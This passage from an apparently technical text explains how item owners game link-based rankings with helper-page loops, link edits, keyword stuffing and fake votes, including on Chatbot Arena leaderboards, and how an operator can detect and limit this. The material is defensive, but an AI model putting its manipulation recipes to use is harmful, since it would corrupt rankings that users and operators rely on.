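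A manipulator may still think the loss worthwhile, since the calculation leaves out what he earns from a better reputation. The model also covers only one item and lets everyone borrow without limit. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for training AI systems. The scheme needs an objective measure of quality to settle the contracts, and revenue per view is a poor one if misleading headlines earn well. A bibliography may earn nothing per view, so its operator would have to fund the payments and find honest judges to settle the contracts.

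## When items change their links or content to rank higher

B's owner can also put B first without touching the feedback. Suppose he creates a helper page, an item that exists only to raise B's score (the literature calls it a Sybil). He removes B's link to q and links B to the helper page instead, and the helper page links only back to B. If h stands for the helper page and w is 0.7, the stationary equation gives four lines:

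r(q) = 0.2 + 0.8 · r(A)

r(A) = 0.8 · 0.7 · r(q)

r(B) = 0.8 · 0.3 · r(q) + 0.8 · r(h)

r(h) = 0.8 · r(B)

The first two lines give r(q) = 0.2/0.552 = 0.362 and r(A) = 0.203. The last two give r(B) = 0.087/0.36 = 0.242. B now ranks above A, although B previously scored 0.133 and A scored 0.311. Users' preferences and the links out of q have not changed.

### How the loop multiplies B's score

A surfer who arrives at B moves to the helper page with probability 1 − α and from there back to B with probability 1 − α. The chance that she visits B again before a restart is therefore (1 − α)², or 0.64. After the second visit she has the same chance of a third, so her expected number of visits is

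1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … = 1 / (1 − (1 − α)²) = 2.78

The loop multiplies the score that B receives from outside by 2.78. B's total score rises by a factor of only 1.8, because surfers who reach B no longer return to q, and the inflow from q drops from 0.133 to 0.087. A loses a third of its score for the same reason, so the ratio of B's score to A's rises by the full factor of 2.78, from 0.43 to 1.19.

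With the more common restart probability of 0.15, the factor is 3.6. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) reports that a two-page loop can often raise a page's PageRank by a factor of 3 to 4.

*Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) shows that B's owner has made the best possible move, provided that no honest item links to his helper pages. When all restarts land on q, a second helper page adds nothing, because no page can send the surfer back to B faster than the first one does. In ordinary PageRank, some restarts also land on each additional helper page, so he would want as many as possible. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina) shows that groups of spammers can all improve their rankings by connecting their pages.

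The trick is even easier if a careless operator has the program add a self-link to every item that has no outgoing links. B's owner then only has to delete B's outgoing link, and the surfer returns to B in one step instead of two. The factor becomes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and B scores 0.435 without a helper page.

### What the loop does to a shared weight

Suppose the operator now refits w to honest judgments, and 70% of users still prefer A. Because of the loop, Luce's rule predicts a preference for A of

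w / (w + 2.78 · (1 − w))

This equals 0.7 when w is 0.87, so gradient descent settles there. A ranks above B again, and the predicted preference between them is correct again. But the score of every honest item that other queries reach by a "shares an author" link drops by more than half, from 0.133 to 0.059.

This can change the order of items that nobody has gamed. Suppose a query cites three papers and shares an author with a fourth, and all four link back to it. At w = 0.7, the fourth paper gets 0.30 of the query's outflow and each cited paper gets 0.23, so the fourth ranks first. At w = 0.87, it gets 0.13 and each cited paper gets 0.29, so it ranks last.

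If the operator fits one w to judgments from many queries, the damage depends on how many of those queries contain a gamed item. The table assumes that every judged query has the three-item graph, with or without B's loop, and that users prefer A 70% of the time in each.

| Judged queries with a loop | Fitted w | Score of an honest author-linked item | First place where B has a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
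| None | 0.70 | 0.133 | – |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.123 | B |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.087 | A |
| All | 0.87 | 0.059 | A |

With a loop, A ranks first only if w is above 0.735. When one query in ten is gamed, refitting therefore lowers honest items' scores and still leaves the gamed item in first place.

### When every owner does the same

A's owner can build a loop too. The table gives the scores of A and B at w = 0.7.

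| | B has no helper page | B has a helper page |
|---|---|---|
| A has no helper page | A 0.311, B 0.133 | A 0.203, B 0.242 |
| A has a helper page | A 0.385, B 0.059 | A 0.311, B 0.133 |

Each owner gains by creating a helper page, whatever the other does. If both create one, A and B end up with their original scores, while q falls from 0.556 to 0.2 and the helper pages hold the score it loses. An owner who doesn't create one when the other does loses a good deal of score, so honest owners also have a reason to create one.

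Owners can also game a ranking by changing the links on their existing pages. In *On the α-Sensitivity of Nash Equilibria in PageRank-Based Network Reputation Games*, Chen, Teng and colleagues study a web in which each owner chooses a page's links to maximise its PageRank. The best choice is to link only to pages from which the surfer is most likely to return before a restart. Earlier work by Hopcroft and Sheldon showed that if every page can reach every other and no owner can gain by changing links, then any two linked pages link to each other. Chen and colleagues add that whether an owner can gain by changing links in such a graph can depend on the restart probability.

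When pages link to whichever pages will send visitors back, a link is no longer evidence that one author admires another's work. Bibliographies are partly protected from this because a published paper can't add citations to later papers, but the links on most web pages and product listings can be changed at any time.

### Why reasonable rules leave an incentive

In Altman and Tennenholtz (2007), *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, the question is whether any ranking rule can remove the incentive to misuse links. The paper leaves helper pages aside and lets each owner change only the links out of his own item. A rule is incentive compatible if these changes never affect the item's own expected position, with a tie counted as the average of the tied places. The order must depend on the links in some way, and the paper considers four further conditions:

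- Minimal fairness: if there are no links, all items tie.
- Weak monotonicity: if every item that links to x also links to y, then y ranks at least as high as x.
- Weak positive response: a new link to y never makes y fall behind an item that it used to match or beat.
- Weak union: placing a second, unconnected graph next to the first doesn't change the order within the first.

PageRank meets all of them. But Altman and Tennenholtz prove that no incentive-compatible rule can combine minimal fairness with any two of the other three. Some rules combine it with one, but they are useless in practice. Under one such rule, all items tie unless a particular item links to a second one. In that case, the second item ranks first and a third ranks last. The first item stays in the middle either way, so its owner has no reason to lie.

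The incentive to change links can be large. *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*, a draft by Altman and Tennenholtz (2006), gives the example of a rule that ranks items by their number of incoming links. If the only links are from one item to all the others, that item ranks last. If its owner deletes those links, all items tie, and in a list of 100 the item gains 49.5 places on average. According to the draft, PageRank also allows gains of about this size.

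The theorem does not strictly cover a walk that always restarts at q, because q would rank first even in a graph without links, which violates minimal fairness. Restarting at a chosen item also matters when owners can create extra items, called Sybils, to improve their ranking. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a wide class of reputation systems cannot fully prevent such gains. As Liu and colleagues summarise the result, it applies to systems that use the links to give each item one score for everybody, while systems that score items from one participant's point of view can be robust.

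*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) studies the trade-offs in making a decentralised reputation system resist Sybils while keeping it general and not requiring trust.

### Spam resistance against distortion

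*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) argues that a ranking needs some trusted items. Without them, a spammer can copy every item and link in the graph at no cost. A rule that uses only links can't distinguish the copy from the original, so one of the two gets at least half of the total score, and it might be the copy.

In this model, a spammer can create new items for free and buy any existing item outside a trusted set. The items he buys make up some share of the total cost of all untrusted items, and he captures some share of the total score. The ranking's spam resistance is the lowest ratio of cost share to score share that he can achieve. PageRank has a spam resistance of zero when its restarts can land on any item.

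Personalized PageRank that restarts at a trusted item has a resistance of at least α. A spammer can keep the surfer among his own pages only until the next restart, which takes 1/α steps on average, so an item with score x can give his pages a combined score of at most about x/α. In the example graph, that limit is 0.133/0.2 = 0.67 for B, and B and its helper page together reach 0.435. The operator can use this limit to decide which items to guard most closely, since those with high scores are worth the most to a buyer. This helps less against B's owner, who doesn't need to buy anything.

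A ranking that gives every untrusted item a score of 0 is perfectly resistant but worthless. Farach-Colton and colleagues therefore also measure a ranking's distortion, which is the largest factor by which any item's score is above or below its score in a walk without restarts, ignoring differences between negligible scores. Personalized PageRank has high distortion because the starting item always gets at least α of the total score. If 1,000 items all link to one another, a walk without restarts gives each of them 0.001. With α = 0.2, the starting item gets at least 200 times as much.

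Their solution is Min-PPR, which they say is the version Google itself used. It computes a separate personalized ranking from each of several trusted items, gives every item the lowest of its scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A trusted item's score is inflated only in the ranking that starts from it, so taking the minimum removes the inflation. With k trusted items, the spam resistance is at least α/(3k) if α is small enough and k is large enough. The distortion is close to 1 if the surfer's position soon stops depending on where she started.

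The constants in the proven guarantee make it much weaker than it sounds. In a graph of a million items where the surfer forgets her starting point after only ten steps, the theorem on distortion requires a restart probability of about 0.00002 or less, far below the usual 0.15. With twelve trusted items, the guaranteed spam resistance is then below one in a million, so the guarantee does not rule out a spammer capturing the entire score for almost nothing. These constants are probably very pessimistic, and Farach-Colton and colleagues report experiments that support their analysis.

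Distortion is also a questionable measure for search. The operator wants the ranking for q to favour items close to q, but distortion counts that as an error. The measure makes more sense for a general ranking of the whole web.

### Counting only the first visit

The loop works because the walk score counts repeat visits. In the form given by Hopcroft and Sheldon, the score is a product of three numbers:

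walk score = α · (chance of reaching the item before a restart) · (expected visits once there)

For B, this was 0.2 · 0.435 · 1.53 = 0.133 before the change and 0.2 · 0.435 · 2.78 = 0.242 after it. The middle factor, 0.435, stays the same because the links out of B matter only after the surfer has reached B. Hopcroft and Sheldon propose ranking items by this factor alone. It is called a hitting-time score because it depends only on how soon the walk first hits the item.

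The table compares the two scores in the example graph. The first two rows use w = 0.7, and the last two give the value of w that best fits a 70-to-30 preference for A.

| | Walk score | Hitting-time score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B before the change | 0.311 and 0.133 | 0.693 and 0.435 |
| A and B after the change | 0.203 and 0.242 | 0.560 and 0.435 |
| Fitted w before the change | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Fitted w after the change | 0.87 | 0.83 |

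A stays ahead, and the fitted weight moves by 0.02 instead of 0.17, so honest author-linked items elsewhere lose far less. None of the papers on hitting time fits edge-type weights, but for an operator who does, this may be hitting time's most useful property. She has to fit w to the hitting-time scores from the beginning, though, because they lie closer together than walk scores and the old w of 0.70 would understate the preference for A.

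B's owner can still lower A's score, from 0.693 to 0.560, by deleting B's link to q, which stops surfers from going on from B to A. B then leads for w up to 0.625, whereas before the deletion it led only if w was below 0.5. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that this harm is limited. An owner can remove only the part of another item's score that passes through his own item first, so he can never overtake an item with at least twice his score. Among items whose scores are at least 1 + γ times his, he can catch up with at most 1/(αγ), which is ten items when α = 0.2 and γ = 0.5.

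Helper pages that receive a share ρ of all restarts can still raise their owner's hitting-time score by up to ρ. Hopcroft and Sheldon's argument that a web spammer would need very many pages for a substantial effect holds for famous pages but not for obscure ones. In a graph of a million items with evenly spread restarts and α = 0.15, a thousand helper pages receive about 0.1% of restarts and can add about 0.00085 to a score. An item that started with a score of 0.0001, already well above average, would gain more than eight times that.

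Liu and colleagues therefore start the walk at the user's own item, so no restarts land on helper pages. They prove that, with this change, an owner who has already deleted his outgoing links gains nothing from any number of helper pages. In simulations with 500 participants, one helper page raised a cheater by roughly 70 places under personalized PageRank, but even 50 made hardly any difference under the personalized hitting-time score.

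They also measured how often honest participants had a successful transaction when they picked the partner with the highest score. Personalized hitting time did best once more than 4% of participants cheated in sparse graphs, or more than 10% in dense ones. With fewer cheaters, PageRank had a slight advantage in sparse graphs, and a plain average of everyone's reports did best in dense ones. Each cheater had ten helper pages, and less trustworthy participants were more likely to cheat. The graphs were artificial, and Liu and colleagues call for tests on real networks.

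Hitting-time scores take longer to compute. An exact calculation for every pair of items grows with the fourth power of the number of items. For a single starting set, Hopcroft and Sheldon have a faster method. The program computes the ordinary walk scores, then sends many surfers out from each item and counts how many return before their first restart. If a share R returns, the hitting-time score is

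walk score · (1 − R) / α

For B with its loop, this gives 0.242 · 0.36/0.2 = 0.435. At α = 0.2, estimating 1 − R to within 10% with 95% confidence takes at most about 5,500 surfers per item. R doesn't depend on where restarts land, so the operator can reuse it for every query until she changes the weights or the links change.

### Changing the text and fitting again

Owners can edit text as easily as links. In ObjectRank, an owner can attract restarts by adding the user's keyword to a page. Hitting-time scores don't prevent this, because a surfer who restarts at B has reached B. Editing text can also create links. If B's owner adds one of q's authors to B's author list, the graph gains a false "shares an author" link between B and q.

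Machine-learning researchers study such reactions as strategic classification, in which people who know how a program scores them change their features to score higher. Performative prediction is the more general case, in which using a model changes the data that will later train it. Regular retraining is a common response, but each round can make a shared weight worse.

In the example graph, the operator has refitted w to 0.87 and A leads again, although B still has its loop. B's owner then rewrites B's text until a quarter of the restarts for this query land on B. The scores become 0.239 for B and 0.233 for A, so B ranks first again. Users still prefer A 70% of the time, and the operator refits once more.

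| Step | w | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Honest graph | 0.70 | A |
| B's owner adds a helper page | 0.70 | B |
| First refit | 0.87 | A |
| B's owner rewrites the text | 0.87 | B |
| Second refit | 0.997 | A |

After the second refit, "shares an author" links have almost no effect on any query. If B's owner attracted 26% of the restarts instead of 25%, no value of w would fit the judgments. Every refit was correct for the pair that users judged, but the operator kept responding to one owner's manipulation by changing a weight shared by thousands of items that were not manipulated.

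She would do better to deal with B directly. If she excludes pairs with a suspicious loop from the fit, w stays at 0.70 and honest items keep their scores. But B still ranks first for its own query until she corrects its score, for example by dividing out the repeat visits.

### Improving an item or only its score

Some changes make an item deserve a higher rank. If B's owner adds a missing experiment, users may come to like B as much as A. A change that only raises the score doesn't change users' preferences. After B's owner added the helper page, Luce's rule predicted that 46% of users would prefer A, but 70% still did. The operator can tell the two kinds of change apart only by asking users for new judgments afterward, because the graph would look the same if B had earned its score.

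Many changes both help users and raise an item's rank. A clearer title, for example, helps users recognise a relevant paper and also matches more queries. Suppose that B has no helper page, w is 0.7, and a new title sends a quarter of the restarts to B. B's predicted share of preferences rises from 30% to 37%. If its real share rises from 30% to 35%, users' preferences account for 5 of the 7 percentage points it gained.

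An honest improvement can also distort a shared weight. If B's new experiment makes users split evenly between A and B, refitting lowers w from 0.70 to 0.50. Author-linked items on other queries then rise from 0.133 to 0.222, although their authors changed nothing. Recording that only B improved would require a separate score for each item.

The changes owners make depend partly on what the ranking rewards. Deleting a link or adding a keyword takes almost no effort, while getting independent authors to cite a paper usually requires writing something worth citing. An operator can therefore give less weight to edge types that an item's owner controls, even if those edges predicted users' preferences well in the past. For example, if "shares an author" comes from a form that owners fill in, it may become a worse predictor once owners know that it affects the ranking.

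## Checking the learned weights before and after use

In the last example, each refit put A back in first place, while the weight on "shares an author" fell almost to zero. An operator who checked only the judged pair would have approved both refits. She needs checks that cover more than the pairs she fitted, and the easiest ones use feedback she already has.

### Error on held-out judgments

The operator sets some judgments aside, fits the weights to the rest, and counts how many of the held-out judgments the new ranking violates. Chakrabarti reports that training on 200 pairs or fewer was enough to learn edge-type weights that did well on this test, as measured on 2,000 other pairs.

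The error can't reach zero when users disagree. If 70% of them prefer A to B, even the best ranking contradicts 30% of the judgments about that pair. The error is therefore only useful when compared with that of the old weights on the same judgments.

Holding out judgments at random can favour a manipulated ranking, because the manipulator's judgments end up in both the training data and the test. Suppose 200 honest users give one judgment each, 140 for A and 60 for B, and B's owner adds 100 for B from a single account. B now leads by 160 to 140. A random fifth of the judgments would contain about 28 for A and 32 for B. The fitted ranking, which puts B first, would violate 47% of these, while putting A first would violate 53%.

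She can instead divide the users into five groups and hold out one group at a time, so that all of the owner's judgments fall into one group. When she tests on any of the other four, the fitted ranking still puts B first but violates 70% of the judgments. The increase from 47% to 70% shows that the weight depends on someone most users disagree with.

An owner with five accounts might have one in each group, which would bring the error back to 47%. Counting each user only once in the test raises the error to 68%. But no split by user will expose a hundred accounts with one judgment each, because they look like a hundred users.

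Splitting by query shows whether the weights work for queries that nobody has judged. The operator should check the average loss here as well as the violations. Suppose helper pages in all the training queries have pushed w to 0.87, and the held-out queries have no helper pages. A still ranks first, so the ranking violates only 30% of the judgments. But the average loss under Luce's rule is 0.71, which is worse than both the 0.61 at w = 0.7 and the 0.69 from guessing.

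The operator should release the new weights only if they beat the old ones on both new users and new queries, and if their error on those tests isn't clearly higher than on the random split. Passing these checks doesn't rule out position bias, because it affects the held-out judgments too.

### Resampling whole users

To estimate how precisely the data determine each weight, which held-out error reveals little about, the operator resamples her users. She draws users at random from her list, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the list. Some users appear more than once and others not at all. She then refits the weights using all the judgments of each user drawn, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for a weight form its interval.

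Drawing single judgments instead would treat them as independent. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that judgments on leaderboards are often not independent, since one person may judge several prompts.

With the owner's single account in the data, resampling judgments gives an interval for w of 0.41 to 0.52, which looks precise. When the operator resamples users instead, w depends on how many times the account is drawn. It is near 0.70 in the roughly 37% of samples that omit the account, near 0.47 in the 37% that include it once, and near 0.35 in the 18% that include it twice. Clusters like these are a reason for her to look for the account responsible.

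A narrow interval can also mislead if the fit includes a complexity term. In the graph with a third edge type, "same conference", comparisons of A and B give no information about the conference weight. But when the default is equal weights, every refit pulls the conference weight towards that default, so resampling 200 users still gives it an interval of about 0.35 to 0.39. The operator should repeat the fit with a different default, such as ObjectRank's weights, which moved the conference weight to 0.08.

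An engineer should not release weights if their intervals include values that would change the first result on important queries. Resampling can't reveal errors that all users share, because every resample contains them.

### Recovering known weights

The operator can also choose a set of weights, simulate users who judge by them, and check whether the fit recovers those weights. The hidden-weight experiments did this mostly to test a method. To test her own data, she should use her real graph, the pairs her users judged, and the same number of judgments from each user, with random errors at a plausible rate.

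She should try several sets of weights, some of them far from the default. If she chooses 0.63 for citations, 0.27 for authors and 0.10 for conferences, and simulates comparisons of A and B only, the fit returns 0.44, 0.19 and 0.37. It returns the same numbers for any other weights with the same ratio of citations to authors. If she had chosen weights close to the default, the fit would have returned almost the correct values even though the judgments contributed nothing.

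The recovered weights need not match the true ones exactly, since Backstrom and Leskovec found that smaller weights can predict better. Counting how often the fitted weights rank the right result first is a more useful check.

If different chosen weights lead to the same learned weights, or the wrong item often ranks first, the operator needs more judgments or different pairs. But success shows only that the data would be sufficient if people followed Luce's rule, which the simulated users are built to follow.

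### Removing a few judgments

A ranking can pass these checks and still depend on a handful of judgments. Huang and colleagues developed a fast way to find them in rankings based on Bradley–Terry scores. Trying every small set of judgments would take far too long, so the program estimates the effect of each one:

change in the gap if the judgment is removed ≈ −(y − p) · leverage

The gap is the difference in score between two models. For a given judgment, y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is the fitted probability that it would win. Leverage measures how strongly the judgment affects the gap. If the first model had a 95% chance of winning, y − p is −0.95 if it loses and 0.05 if it wins, so one surprising loss can affect the gap as much as 19 expected wins.

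The program starts with the two closest models on either side of the boundary, such as first and second place. It removes the judgments that most support their order, up to a set limit, and refits the scores. If the order hasn't changed, it tries the next pair. On about 50,000 judgments, this takes less than three minutes on a personal computer. Every change the program reports is real because it refits the scores, but it can miss some changes.

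On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model. In both votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the votes at random, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and on the other eight datasets it never changed. Random removal and resampling are therefore poor ways to check whether the top rank depends on a few votes.

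Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also searched for votes to reverse. The table gives the number of votes each search needed to change the top model.

| Dataset | Votes | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
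| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two searches give numbers that differ tenfold on WebDev Arena, where models build web applications. Different treatment of ties may explain part of this, but neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible number, so an operator whose search finds nothing can't conclude that her ranking is safe.

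MT-bench was the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions helped. It also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

Leaderboards that allow for uncertainty are harder to upset, but removing data can still change them. One common rule places a model below another only if their intervals don't overlap. Under this rule, 29 removals changed the set of models in first place on Chatbot Arena. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower model to end up ahead with no overlap, they needed 13 times as many changes on average.

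The same estimate works for edge-type weights, since it needs only the slope and curvature of the loss. Suppose 700 of 1,000 judgments favour A over B, so w is 0.70. Reversing the order of A and B would require removing 401 of those 700 judgments. But if the top two items for another query swap places at w = 0.69, removing 33 is enough to reverse them. The operator therefore has to run the check on the queries that matter to her, including those without any judgments.

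A small number often means only that two items are nearly tied, but the operator should still read the judgments the program picks out. If they come from one account or look like mistakes, she should hold the release and refit the weights without them.

### Simulated fake votes and helper pages

Removing judgments doesn't show what a manipulator could do by adding them. For two items with free scores, the fake-vote formula shows this, but with shared weights the operator has to add fake votes to a copy of her data and refit the weights. The result to report is the smallest number of added votes that changes the top results.

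*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports how many votes it takes to change a language model's rank. Moving a high-ranked model one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Raising the fifth-placed model by four places took 3,127, while the lowest-ranked model in the test needed only 381, partly because low-ranked models have fewer votes to begin with.

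The simulated manipulator should also vote on pairs that don't include his own item. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule of voting for the target model if it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models. The rule doesn't require a refit after each vote, so simulating it takes little compute. On a set of about 100,000 real votes, adding less than 2% more was enough to raise the target two or three places. Min and colleagues found that filters reduce such gains but don't remove them, so the operator should run the test with her filters on and let the manipulator adapt to them.

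Some manipulation requires no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues also raised models' rankings by adding prompts in languages where those models do well. Someone who can submit queries could shift a shared weight in the same way. In the earlier example, the right w was 0.9 for half of the queries and 0.5 for the rest. Even if every judgment is honest, doubling the number of judgments on the second kind of query lowers the pooled w from 0.70 to 0.63.

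To test the effect of helper pages, the program takes each item near the top, redirects its links to a new page that links back, and recomputes the walk. In the example graph, one helper page lets B overtake A unless A's score is at least 2.78 times B's. The nearest equivalent on a leaderboard is to enter copies of a model that the target beats more often than its rivals do. Fleisig and colleagues found that ten copies usually raised the target by one to seven places, and raised one model from 19th to 4th.

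The threshold for stopping a release depends on who can add pages. If anyone can, a result of one helper page is a good reason to wait. In a bibliography with strict entry rules, the same result may be acceptable. The simulation covers only the methods the operator thought of, so the true smallest number of helper pages may be lower than the simulated one.

### Comparing with the old ranking on logged clicks

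Weights that pass other checks may still serve users worse than the old ones. The operator can check for this before release by using clicks on the old ranking to estimate how many clicks the new one would have received. For each click, she divides the chance that users would look at the item in the new ranking by the chance that they looked at it in the old one, then adds up the results.

In the earlier click log, B got 40 clicks in first place and A got 30 in second, where only half of the users looked. If the two swap places, A's 30 clicks should become 30 · 1/0.5 = 60 and B's 40 should become 40 · 0.5/1 = 20, for a total of 80 clicks instead of 70.

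A few clicks far down the page can dominate this estimate, as they can with propensity weighting. Doubly robust estimation reduces the problem by starting from a prediction and using the clicks only to correct it. If a model predicts that half of the users who look at A will click it, the predicted number of clicks is 50 in first place and 25 in second. A actually received 30 clicks in second place, so the estimate for first place is 50 + (30 − 25)/0.5 = 60, as before. Only the five-click difference is scaled up, so chance has less effect when the prediction is good.

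When clicks are scarce, a bad prediction can make a ranking worse. In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) simulated clicks on three public datasets of graded search results. With fewer than about 100,000 queries, rankings learned by doubly robust estimation were much worse than the ranking already in use. *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (2026) reports better results with small samples when the top and lower places are learned in different ways.

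### Staying close to a trusted ranking

One remedy is to let the new ranking depart from the old one only as far as the data justify. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, calls a new ranking safe if it performs at least as well as the one in use. A method from *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023) subtracts a penalty from the estimated clicks per session:

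estimate − √( (Z/N) · ((1 − δ)/δ) · D )

Here N is the number of sessions, δ is the permitted chance that the true value is lower than the result, and Z is the sum of the propensities of all positions. D measures how differently the two rankings distribute users' attention, and is 1 if they distribute it identically.

In the click log, Z is 1.5, and swapping A and B gives D = 1.5. With δ = 0.05 and 100 sessions, the result is 0.15 for the new order and 0.17 for the old one, so B stays first. With 200 sessions at the same click rates, the new order has the higher result, 0.34 compared with 0.32.

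The guarantee holds only if users behave as the click model assumes. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose a second method, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), which doesn't need that assumption. It gives no credit for increasing an item's visibility beyond a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.5, A gets credit for 45 clicks instead of 60, and the new order totals 65, which is less than the old order's 70. If the factor is 2, the new order totals 80 and scores higher than the old one.

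In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, both methods matched the ranking in use after about 500 queries. The researchers then reversed the users' behaviour, so that good results got fewer clicks than bad ones. The penalty method failed badly because its penalty shrinks as data accumulates. With PRPO, losses never exceeded about 10%, 12% and 20% on the three datasets, even when visibility could change by a factor of four.

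However, those limits were fixed. Gupta and colleagues also recommend loosening them as data accumulate so that the ranking can improve further, but this gradually removes the protection. An operator who expects manipulated clicks should keep the limits fixed.

PRPO works with gradient descent, so an operator could use it to fit edge-type weights, but its tests used ordinary lists of features. PRPO gives no credit for raising an item beyond a set limit, but because items share weights, the item can still rise past that limit if training on other items increases those weights. Before release, the operator should measure how far items move and stop the release if any important item exceeds the limit.

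### A live trial

Logged clicks can't show how users react to items the old ranking never displayed, so the operator shows the new ranking to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. She should assign whole users instead of single sessions, for the same reason she resampled whole users.

Detecting a small difference between two rankings takes a large trial. If 30% of users click a result under the old ranking and 31% under the new one, the trial needs about 33,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mixing both rankings in one list, as in the live test on scientific articles, usually takes fewer users because each person sees results from both.

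She should decide in advance how large a loss will end the trial, and check groups such as phone users separately, because an average can hide their losses. A trial is too short and too small to show how owners will respond. B's owner, for example, has little reason to build a helper page for a ranking that 1% of users see.

### What to watch after release

At every refit, the operator should compare the new weights with the previous ones and with the first version she trusted, because small changes add up. If each release is allowed to raise an item's visibility by 15%, five releases can double it. She should also check whether a weight keeps moving in the same direction. A weight that moves by 0.02 at each refit may stay within its interval every time, but five random moves would all go the same way only once in 16 cases. A steady drift may reflect a real change in taste, so she should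 test the new weights on fresh judgments before undoing it.

A burst of feedback for one item is easier to spot. If an item normally gets four clicks a day and clicks arrive independently, it will get 15 or more on about one day in 50,000. An alarm set at 15 clicks would then give one false alarm every five days across 10,000 such items. Real clicks come in waves, for example after a news story, so false alarms will be more frequent than that. While investigating an alarm, the operator can leave the item's recent feedback out of the next refit without removing the item from the results. A manipulator who adds only one click a day will not trigger the alarm.

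To catch slower manipulation, she needs judgments that owners can't influence. Each month, experts could compare 200 randomly chosen pairs without seeing how the items rank. The Baidu data suggest that clicks and expert judgments may differ even when everyone is honest, so she should watch for changes in the difference. Suppose both used to favour cited items 70% of the time, and the figure from clicks falls to 60% while the experts' stays at 70%. The margin of error on 200 expert judgments is about six points, so she should investigate a ten-point gap and stop refitting to clicks until she can explain it.

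She should also keep the last trusted weights so she can restore them quickly. Restoring them undoes the effect of bad feedback on the weights but doesn't remove helper pages from the graph.
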